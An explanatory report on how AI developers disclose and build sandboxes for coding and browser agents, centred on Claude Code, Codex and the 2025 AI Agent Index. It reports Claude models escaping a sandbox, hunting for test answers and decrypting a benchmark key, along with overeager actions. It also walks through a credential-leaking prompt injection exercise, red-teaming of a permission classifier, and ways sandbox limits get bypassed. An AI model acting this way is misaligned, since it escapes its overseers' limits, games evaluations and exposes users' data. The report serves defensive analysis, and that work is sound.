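# How AI developers publish the sandbox designs of their agents, and what outsiders can check

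## What a sandbox does for an AI agent, and what a developer can publish about it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files or use a network over many steps. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. When a programmer asks for a bug fix, the agent reads the project, changes some files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives it context and carries out the actions it requests, often with the same rights on the computer as the person who started the harness.

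A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program, and every program it starts, can read, write and connect to. Sandboxes are much older than AI agents. Web browsers have long confined the processes that display web pages, because those processes handle material from strangers. Agents also handle material from strangers, and they can act on it. Containment is the wider term for all the limits on what an agent can do, as distinct from the training and instructions that shape what it tends to do. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, whose coding agent is Codex, published detailed accounts of how they contain their agents. Such an account is a containment disclosure, and its value depends on how much of it an outsider can check.

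### One command, from the model to the operating system

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a project's tests. The model responds with a request to execute the test command. The harness checks its approval policy to determine whether it must stop and ask the user first. If not, it starts the command as a new process. To open a file or a network connection, that process must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel either performs the operation or returns an error. The harness then adds the command's output to the model's context, and the model produces its next request.

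A developer can set limits at several points along this path. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask before crossing them. The boundaries apply both to Codex's built-in file operations and to the programs it runs, such as git, package managers and test runners. This matters because a single test script may start dozens of other programs that the model never named and the user never saw in an approval prompt.

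A sandbox usually lets the agent write files only inside a chosen project folder, called the workspace. Codex users can make additional folders writable and can block the agent from reading particular files, such as those that hold local secrets. Limits on reading are easy to neglect, but an agent can leak any file it can read if it has a way to send data out. Egress control limits where data can go from inside the sandbox. It may cut off the network altogether, or send traffic through a proxy that blocks every destination not on a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist.

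Credentials are safest outside the sandbox, because a password or access key gives its holder powers on other machines, where the sandbox has no effect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't be stolen from it.

Some tasks need to cross the sandbox's boundary, so somebody or something must have the authority to let them. In Codex, users can write rules that allow certain commands to run outside the sandbox, or choose a mode that removes it. Anthropic warns that when a process outside the sandbox decides command by command whether to enforce it, a tired user's click or a prompt injection can let a command run outside the sandbox. Prompt injection is text that reaches the model and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A description of a sandbox that omits who can lift it therefore leaves out a large part of the design.

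### What each mechanism shares with the host

The mechanisms that enforce these limits differ in how much they separate the agent's commands from the host, the computer that runs the sandbox. The lightest mechanisms run the commands on the host's own kernel, which blocks certain operations.

On macOS, this mechanism is Seatbelt, which Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, both use. A process restricts itself with a policy that also applies to its child processes, according to Chromium's documentation for its browser sandbox. *Sandboxing on macOS* (bdash, 2024) explains that the macOS kernel enforces the policy. A minimal policy has three short statements: a version number, a rule that denies everything by default, and a rule that allows reading within the user's home folder. A program under this policy can read all the user's files but do nothing else. Apple does not officially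 document the policy language, so the Chromium engineers kerrnel and rsesek wrote their own description of it in a 2020 design document. Outsiders who read a Seatbelt policy therefore rely partly on unofficial accounts of what its terms mean.

On Linux, developers combine several tools that each provide part of a sandbox. Codex and Claude Code both use one of these, Bubblewrap, which starts a program with an empty filesystem and adds only the folders that the caller specifies, read-only if desired. It can also hide other processes and give the program a private network with no outside connection. But Bubblewrap's maintainers stress that it is a tool for constructing sandboxes and has no security policy of its own. The protection is "entirely determined by the arguments" that the calling program passes to it. If those arguments let the sandboxed program connect to the wrong system service,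 the program may be able to run commands outside the sandbox.

Landlock, another Linux feature, lets any process restrict itself without administrator rights. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that child processes inherit these restrictions and that nothing can remove them afterwards, though a process can add more. Landlock's network rules work by port number, so they can permit web traffic in general but cannot restrict it to particular websites. A domain allowlist therefore needs another component, such as a proxy. Limits on network connections arrived only with the fourth version of Landlock's interface, and the pattern that Salaün recommends to programmers drops any restriction that the running kernel does not support and applies the rest. The same agent may therefore run under weaker limits on a machine with an older kernel.

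Seccomp filters system calls by their number and direct arguments, which reduces how much kernel code a hostile program can reach. It cannot follow a pointer to read a file name, so it cannot protect one file while exposing another. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and that sandbox builders should use it alongside other tools.

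With all of these, the agent's commands still run on the host's kernel, and an exploitable bug in the part of the kernel they can reach can defeat the whole sandbox. Ordinary containers have the same weakness. A container gives a program its own filesystem and its own view of processes and the network, which makes it look like a separate machine, but it uses the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports that querying the kernel version from inside one container product returned the host's exact version string.

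gVisor, an open-source sandbox that Anthropic uses to run code in its chat product claude.ai, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host and reimplements Linux in the programming language Go. If a sandboxed process requests its own identification number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in a private table and returns it, and the host's kernel never receives a call. Some operations do need the host, such as reading a file stored there, and for these the Sentry makes its own calls from a short permitted list. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, as gVisor's developers explain. The price is that a program cannot use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks. The processor remains shared, so gVisor does not stop attacks that infer secrets from the processor's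 behaviour.

A virtual machine separates an agent from the host more than the other designs do. It is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor manages the few routes between it and the host. It still shares the host's physical hardware and depends on the hypervisor. It also needs reserved memory and must boot a full operating system. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but their *Security Model* warns that the code that simulates hardware devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that virtualization hardware alone does not make a system more or less secure.

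The order of separation is therefore a fair guide to how hard it is to attack the host's kernel, but a much poorer guide to whether an agent can leak a customer's documents. If a developer connects the documents folder to a virtual machine with open network access, the agent can send the documents out using ordinary permitted operations, without exploiting a kernel bug. An outsider can learn rather little from a mechanism's name without knowing its settings.

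### Why a hard limit works whatever the cause

Anthropic sorts the risks to agents into three categories. The first is user misuse, which can be malicious or careless, as when someone has the agent run a destructive command they do not understand. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. The company does not expect better models to remove this risk, because they make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody wrote down. The third is outside attackers, who may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

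Training, instructions and classifiers (smaller models that screen requests or actions) work against all three by making a harmful action less likely. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on a prompt injection test from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers could adapt, they succeeded within 100 attempts in 5 to 6% of cases. These are strong results, but an attacker who loses nothing by failing can keep trying, and rare errors have many chances to occur when an agent runs thousands of sessions.

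A limit in the environment applies whatever the agent's reason for making a request. If the sandbox has no route to an outside server, neither a confused model nor a hijacked one can reach that server. But sandboxes are software and have bugs. More fundamentally, a limit only constrains those who cannot remove it. A local sandbox protects a careless user well enough, but a malicious user who owns the computer can switch it off.

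### Blast radius and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's engineers divide the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They call the most damage an agent could do with the access it has its "blast radius". They think that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the blast radius grows as models become more capable and companies give them more access. They cite Claude Mythos Preview as a model whose blast radius was too large to ship.

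Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 7 April, announced that the company would not make the model generally available, largely because of its cybersecurity skills. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work. The company added in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on dangerous capabilities, so outsiders cannot check the decision against that policy.

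This is a somewhat loose example of containment. According to the system card, Anthropic withheld the model because broad availability could speed up attacks. That is mainly a worry about misuse, and a sandbox on the customer's own machine would do little about it. A better example is the 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic held, for the first time, before allowing widespread internal use in February, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The withholding was also temporary. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards intended to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it.

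### Four grades of evidence

Most users will never see the settings that determine how much damage an agent could do on their machine. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) complained on 30 May 2026 that sandbox products are rarely documented thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. His short post, *How we contain Claude across products*, takes its title from Anthropic's article, which he praised as an exception. The article persuaded him to take another look at the company's open-source sandbox tool.

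Besides describing the sandbox's design, a developer can publish its source code, its default settings, past failures and the findings of outside reviewers. Some of these support a claim better than others. The table shows four grades of evidence for the common claim that network access is off by default.

| Grade | Meaning | Support for "network access is off by default" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The developer says it | A sentence in an article or manual, such as Anthropic's that in Claude Code's sandbox "network is denied by default" |
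| Inspectable | The code or settings are public | Source code that contains both the default value and the logic that enforces it |
| Testable | A user can test it | A fresh installation with unchanged settings, in which a sandboxed command tries to reach an outside server and fails |
| Examined | An outsider with inside access has reported on it | A reviewer's report on the code, the settings and the version that customers actually receive |

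Anthropic published the code of its sandbox runtime so that others could audit the boundary. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, a security advisory, reports that the runtime did not properly enforce the network limit if the policy listed no allowed domains, though an empty list should be the strictest setting. Sandboxed code could then make requests to the outside. An outside developer reported the problem, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16. Nobody could have found the flaw in a written description of the design, and even someone reading the code might have assumed it worked as intended. A test with an empty list would probably have exposed the flaw quickly.

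If a test shows that a sandbox blocks a connection on one version of macOS, that is weak evidence that it does so on Linux or in next month's release, and it doesn't show that other types of connection are blocked. Users of a hosted product can check even less. Someone running code in a gVisor sandbox can request the kernel's log and get gVisor's own joke messages instead of the host's log, which is decent evidence that gVisor is present. But users can't see the network rules on the provider's servers, so a report from an outsider with access to the provider's systems would add the most there.

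A developer that says network access is "off by default" also needs to specify which parts of the product this covers. It can be true of the commands an agent starts while the product as a whole remains online. The harness must reach the model, which for Claude and Codex normally means connecting to the developer's servers, and some tools may run outside the sandbox with their own connections.

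## What thirty agent products disclosed by the end of 2025

Most developers of AI agents published little about containment before 2026. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what was public about 30 agent products on 31 December 2025, and found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for only nine. The Index is a useful baseline for the disclosures of 2026, but it covers what developers documented, which can differ a good deal from what they built.

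### How the researchers compiled the Index

The researchers first gathered 95 candidates with the help of language models that could search the web. To qualify, a product had to pursue broad goals over several steps with limited supervision and make real changes through its tools. The public had to be able to use it without engineering skills. It also needed a large audience, a prominent developer or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final 30 are 12 chat applications with tools, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses set up agents to automate routine work.

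The researchers left out products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but kept Claude Code because it can do general tasks through code. Leaving out the coding products probably lowers the count of documented sandboxes, because coding agents often run commands on the user's own computer, so their developers have an unusually strong reason to build a sandbox and explain it.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, or 1,350 in all. The field on sandboxing and containment covers whether the agent runs in a virtual machine, on the user's computer or somewhere else, and how that environment interacts with its surroundings. For hosted products, the researchers wanted details of containment beyond a general description of the infrastructure. Seven researchers each filled in particular categories of fields for every product, which helps keep the standard consistent.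 Another author reviewed every entry. The team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to search for further errors, checking its suggestions by hand.

The Index's researchers relied on public material such as manuals, websites, demonstrations and policies. They sometimes opened an account to look at a product's interface, but they ran no tests. Although seven of the developers had published the code of their agent's harness or framework, the researchers read only the documentation and did not examine the code. All the evidence in the Index is therefore of the lowest grade, "stated", even for Codex, whose harness anyone can inspect.

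The researchers sent developers drafts of their entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for comments by 11 January 2026, a period that included the end-of-year holidays. About 23% of developers had responded in some way by publication, but the researchers received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products. Most of the Index is therefore based on what the researchers could find on their own, and if they overlooked a page in a developer's help centre, the developer probably did not point it out.

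### Containment in the counts

The nine products with a documented sandbox or virtual machine were mainly developer tools and browser agents. The documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described optional guardrails but no containment. Guardrails are a looser category that includes filters on what a model receives or produces. Optional guardrails have no effect until the customer turns them on.

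A missing sandbox also has different consequences on an enterprise platform, because many of these agents never run commands on a computer. They update customer records through connections to a company's databases, so the damage they can do depends mostly on the permissions those connections give them. HubSpot's Breeze Agents, one of the paper's case studies, work mainly with internal databases and organisational tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox. That description seems a little generous, since an agent with permission to edit every customer record could ruin all of them without contacting an outside server. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

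The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with about 8% of the fields outside the safety category. Enterprise platforms lacked information for 66% of their safety fields, browser agents for 60%, and chat applications for 44%. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in just one.

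One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and it may be empty because a product had none. Only eight products had a known incident or a reported security concern, so up to 22 of the 135 empty fields could belong to products with nothing to report. Without that field, more than half of the safety fields would still be empty. Staufer and colleagues call the reporting selective because nine products came with capability benchmark results and only five with internal safety results.

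The researchers counted four products with their own system card (a developer's report on the safety tests of a model or product): ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The count is somewhat uncertain, because a case study in the same paper describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two products with such a card, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name in the AI Agent Index's own list of 30 products. For Claude Code, the researchers cite the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card has a section on the misuse of agents, but a model's card can describe how the model behaves as an agent without covering the software that confines it.

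The figures for outside testing also leave four of the thirty products unexplained. The researchers found third-party tests of three products (Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and no information on such tests for 23. ChatGPT Agent may be one of the four, because its entry in the public database lists an outside tester, SecureBio.

The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry names four organisations that evaluated the underlying GPT-5 model for biological risks, hacking skills, autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For Codex, the security company Irregular tested skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, according to an addendum to OpenAI's system card. Such tests help a developer judge how strong a sandbox needs to be, but do not show whether the sandbox that customers receive is strong enough. None of these entries mentions an outside examination of the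 sandbox itself.

Bug bounties and other programmes that let outsiders report flaws, sometimes for a reward, were much more common and covered 18 products. Having such a programme is not evidence of how a product's sandbox is designed. The count may be too low, because the researchers found OpenAI's general bug bounty for ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent but recorded none for Codex.

### ChatGPT Agent and Comet

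OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 for tasks such as booking appointments and making slideshows. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, it works on a hosted "virtual computer" instead of the user's machine, using a virtual browser and a terminal with limited network access. Users must approve certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart, and oversee the agent during sensitive tasks.

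Running the agent away from the user's laptop limits it, because commands in its terminal do not act directly on the laptop. But "virtual computer" is a description for customers and doesn't establish that each user gets a separate virtual machine. The entry also omits which destinations the terminal can reach and who can change that list. The browser must reach ordinary websites to be useful, so restricting the terminal closes only one of the routes by which data could leave.

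OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent lists tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), false statements, bias, hacking, autonomy, and biological and chemical dangers. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It disabled the agent's memory at launch, which presumably left a hijacked agent with less personal information to leak.

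Most of these tests measure what the model can do or tends to do. The prompt injection tests come closest to testing containment, but they measure how often an attack succeeds rather than how much damage a successful attack could do. OpenAI ran them on internal datasets, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly. A long system card can therefore include little about containment.

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, in the same month. Staufer and colleagues place it at the highest levels of autonomy in the Index because users can stop the agent but have little opportunity to steer it during a task. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025) explains that the agent can act in accounts where the user is already logged in, including email and banking. It could therefore do a lot of damage even if it never touches a file on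 the user's computer.

The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry has "None found" for sandboxing, internal safety results and third-party testing. The technical safeguards it lists all concern prompt injection. One is BrowseSafe, Perplexity's detector for malicious instructions in web pages, which is over 90% accurate by the company's figures. A detector with this accuracy is useful but will miss some attacks, and Perplexity had documented no containment that would limit the damage.

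### What "None found" means

Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they could confirm that something was absent. Counting the entries can easily obscure this difference. The 21 products outside the group of nine lack a documented sandbox, but some may well have an undocumented one.

The Index listed "none found" for third-party testing of Comet, which was a fair description of the public record at the time. Seven weeks after the Index's cutoff date, Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) revealed that Perplexity had hired the security company to audit the browser's AI features before launch. The Index's entry on sandboxing could also omit measures that Perplexity had not made public. Comet may have the usual browser sandbox for web pages, although this would not by itself stop an agent from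 misusing an account that the user has logged into.

Undocumented containment is still a problem for customers. A company choosing between two agents can't distinguish a developer that built a good sandbox but didn't document it from one that built none. Outside researchers also can't check a limit if they don't know what it is supposed to block.

### What a filled field contains

The public database also shows that a field could count as filled with only a few words. Filled fields average 14 words across the whole AI Agent Index. For sandboxing, the *Codex* entry has seven words, and the entry for *Gemini CLI*, Google's command-line agent, has a single clause. The *Claude Code* entry is longer, at about 50 words.

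| Product | Content of the sandboxing field | Left open in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | "Yes, using OS specific sandbox by default" | Which files and network destinations the sandbox blocks |
| Gemini CLI | "All tools are subject to restrictions enforced by sandboxing" | Whether the sandbox is on by default |
| Claude Code | File and network isolation for shell commands, which the user enables; writing only in the starting folder and its subfolders | Which network destinations remain open |
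| ChatGPT Agent | A hosted "virtual computer" and a "virtual browser" | The isolation mechanism and the network rules |
| ChatGPT | None found | Whether there is any containment |
| Comet | None found | Whether there is any containment |

In the first three rows, Codex starts with its sandbox on, Claude Code's users have to turn theirs on, and the default for Gemini CLI is unclear from its entry. A simple count of documented sandboxes hides these differences. It would be better to count sandboxes that are on by default separately from those that users must find and enable, since many users never change a default.

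The sandboxing entries are short partly because the researchers had 1,350 fields to fill and sometimes recorded facts about containment under other headings. ChatGPT Agent's limited terminal appears under "Action space". Codex's entry has a fuller account under user approval. The command-line version starts in a read-only mode, allows writing inside a folder once the user marks it as trusted, and interrupts the user when it needs to leave that folder or rerun something outside the sandbox. The seven words in the sandboxing field therefore understate what OpenAI disclosed.

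The entries can also differ between products from the same developer. OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent, which have separate rows, but the researchers found a description of containment for only one. A developer's reputation for openness is therefore a weak guide to what it discloses about a particular product.

### Later versions of the Index

The counts have not changed since February 2026. In June, Staufer and colleagues published the paper at FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference on fairness and accountability in computing, with the same figures for empty safety fields and system cards. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page had the same headline figures in July, and the database still offered the 2025 edition in late August. The researchers accept corrections through a form on their website.

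The Index also does not show whether disclosure was improving before 2026. The first edition covered 67 agents, chosen by broader criteria, and the researchers kept only nine of its fields unchanged. The second edition records disclosure as of a single day, before the disclosures of 2026.

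## Claude Code: a sandbox on the developer's own machine

Claude Code was the only product in the AI Agent Index with information in every safety field, and Anthropic has published much more about it since. It runs on a programmer's own computer, where it can reach the programmer's files, command line and network. Anthropic first relied on approval prompts, which ask the user to permit an action before the agent takes it. It later added a sandbox, and then auto mode, in which a classifier decides in the user's place. The product still has all three, so a user's protection depends on which are enabled.

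### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers who could read a shell command and judge its risk. Within weeks, the company noticed approval fatigue, meaning that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Users approved about 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. The company's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

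A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention on its own, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The later article has better evidence, from a study of 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through, the research vendor running the sessions changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at stake and may have been less careful than they would be at work, but low stakes alone would not explain the decline.

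Many users had stopped answering prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

### The sandbox and its network proxy

Anthropic released a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands in October 2025. It sets limits in advance so that commands can run within them without the user's approval. A sandboxed command can read most of the computer, but it can write only in the workspace and a temporary folder, and it has no direct network access. Seatbelt enforces these limits on macOS, and Bubblewrap enforces them on Linux.

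Anthropic reports in its launch announcement, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% "in our internal usage". The announcement does not specify how many staff the figure covers or over what period. Teams whose work involves many outside services would probably see a smaller reduction. The figure also measures convenience more than safety, because it counts interruptions avoided.

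In the same announcement, Anthropic claims that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys", the files that let a programmer log in to other machines. But Anthropic now documents that sandboxed commands can read credential files under the default settings. If a hijacked command reads a key, only the network limit stops it from sending the key elsewhere.

That limit depends on a proxy, which Claude Code runs on the user's machine but outside the sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network environment with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Suppose a command tries to download a software package:

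1. The download tool finds the proxy's address in variables that Claude Code sets for sandboxed commands, and sends the proxy the name of the site it wants.
2. The proxy compares that name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, so the command normally has to wait while Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the site for the session or permanently.
3. If the user agrees, the proxy looks up the site's address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or another local address, and otherwise forwards the traffic.

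Programs that ignore the proxy, such as most database drivers, cannot connect. The proxy relies on the domain name that the sandboxed program gives it and, by default, does not decrypt the traffic to check. Anthropic warns that a program may therefore be able to reach sites that are not on the list. It also warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let a program send data out of the sandbox.

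### Which process can run a command outside the sandbox

The main Claude Code process runs outside the sandbox with the user's rights, and it decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may request to retry it outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt labelled "unsandboxed". In auto mode, the classifier decides whether to allow the retry. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without approval.

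Some users will approve such a retry without knowing it. Claude Code lets them write rules that skip the prompt for particular commands, and these rules also approve running those commands outside the sandbox. Someone who has allowed a download tool this way has therefore also allowed it to run with no network limit. Users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox, which they need to do for Docker, a container tool that doesn't work inside it.

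Other parts of Claude Code run outside the sandbox. Its built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, Claude's file reader can still open it, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the web fetcher. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, have the user's full access. So do local MCP servers, the programs that connect the agent to other tools and data.

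To cover all of these, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running Claude Code entirely inside the sandbox runtime, a container, or a virtual machine. It describes the built-in sandbox as insufficient on its own for fully unattended work.

### Defaults and what people can change

The sandbox is off until the user turns it on, so Anthropic's statement that it denies network access by default applies only after that. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. On ordinary Windows, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox.

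The table shows the main defaults that Anthropic documented in October 2026, with the stricter choices available.

| Question | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No | On for one project, for all of a user's projects or for an organisation |
| What happens if it cannot start? | Commands run without it | Claude Code exits at startup |
| Can a blocked command run again outside it? | Yes, if the permission mode or a rule allows it | Claude Code ignores the request |
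| Which sites can a sandboxed command reach? | None until someone or something approves them, except in bypass mode | Listed sites only, with no prompt |
| Which files can a sandboxed command read? | Nearly all, including credential files | Chosen files blocked, or all user files outside the working folders |

Bypass mode removes much of the sandbox's protection, even for people who have turned the sandbox on. Unless they have locked the list of sites, a sandboxed command can reach any destination they haven't explicitly denied, and blocked commands can run again outside the sandbox without a prompt.

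Users can protect their credentials by blocking sandboxed commands from reading a secret or by masking it. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value when the request goes to an approved site, so the command can use an access key without holding it. On macOS, Claude Code can mask only secrets stored in environment variables, and it blocks credential files entirely. Users have to list each secret because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

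Administrators can require the sandbox through managed settings, which override a developer's own. They can make Claude Code refuse to start without it, forbid retries outside it and lock the list of permitted sites. But Anthropic acknowledges that administrators can't lock most of the settings that loosen the sandbox. Developers can still list commands to run outside it or add folders where commands can write.

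Project settings are more worrying than a developer's own choices because they can arrive with code that a stranger wrote. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off. The user's choice now takes precedence, but a project can still weaken the sandbox through some other settings unless an administrator or the user has set the stricter options.

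### Auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode to avoid constant prompts without switching off every check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code first allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a language model that acts as a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions Claude has requested, but not Claude's explanations or the material Claude has read. This makes it harder for Claude to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, or for a malicious web page to influence it directly.

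The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, tuned to be cautious, either allows an action or flags it. The model then reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

| Test set | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
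|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents: share of benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. An overeager action is meant to help the user but goes beyond what they authorised, such as deleting remote branches when asked to "clean up old branches". In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

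The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The standard 95% confidence interval for nine misses out of 52 is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those could be harder to catch.

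If an agent attempts five overeager actions and the classifier misses each one independently at the 17% rate, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.83^5, or about 61%. At the ends of the confidence interval, this probability would be about 38% or 83%. In practice the misses are probably correlated, because a classifier that misreads the user's consent once may misread it the same way again. This makes it less likely that at least one action gets through, but more likely that several do.

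The miss rate also depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but its scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous actions that resulted. The paper attributes the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. It describes the 17% as coming from production traffic, but that figure comes from the small selected set.

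Of the 253 actions examined, 93 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. Agents often used such edits to do what they would otherwise have done with a shell command. Even among the 160 actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. So the exemption for project files explains only part of the result, and the rest comes from the difficulty of judging what a vague request permits.

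In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. But Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who reads every prompt.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

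Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to attack the classifier. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen the classifier, and the miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had missed before, which is a more convincing result.

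In a separate test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models, and none succeeded in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Auto mode therefore had very little to stop, and the test mostly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

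Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. People on these plans who keep the default settings therefore have the classifier on and the sandbox off. These defaults do not fit well with the advice in Anthropic's containment article, which calls auto mode "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

When auto mode appeared, Willison argued that the default should instead be a sandbox that limits access to files and network connections by fixed rules. He has the better argument on security, because auto mode's classifier can misjudge a command that a fixed rule would block. But some common tools fail inside the sandbox and users must configure exceptions for them, so Anthropic could reasonably fear that many people would switch it off.

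### Project settings that took effect too early

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project affect the computer before the user had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings file during startup and ran a hook defined in it, so a developer who opened a stranger's project just to review it could have run the stranger's code.

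All three fixes made Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the trust prompt before it reads or runs a project's own configuration. The model had no part in this failure, so better training would not have prevented it. The sandbox for shell commands would probably not have helped either, since hooks run outside it.

### The prompt that an employee pasted

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. It looked like ordinary setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. The colleague pasted it into Claude Code. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the data in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably one attack worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general.

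Defences against prompt injection usually look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, or that arrive in a web page or file. Here the instructions came from the user, so Claude had little reason to treat them as an attack. Auto mode's classifier has a similar problem, because it treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorised. An approval prompt would have left the decision to the same deceived employee.

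Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment work reliably in this situation, because they block a connection or make a file unreadable whatever the user wanted. That conclusion may now be slightly too strong. In August 2026, Anthropic described a newer rule that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks for it. This rule doesn't depend on the user's intent either, but the classifier still has to recognise the leak.

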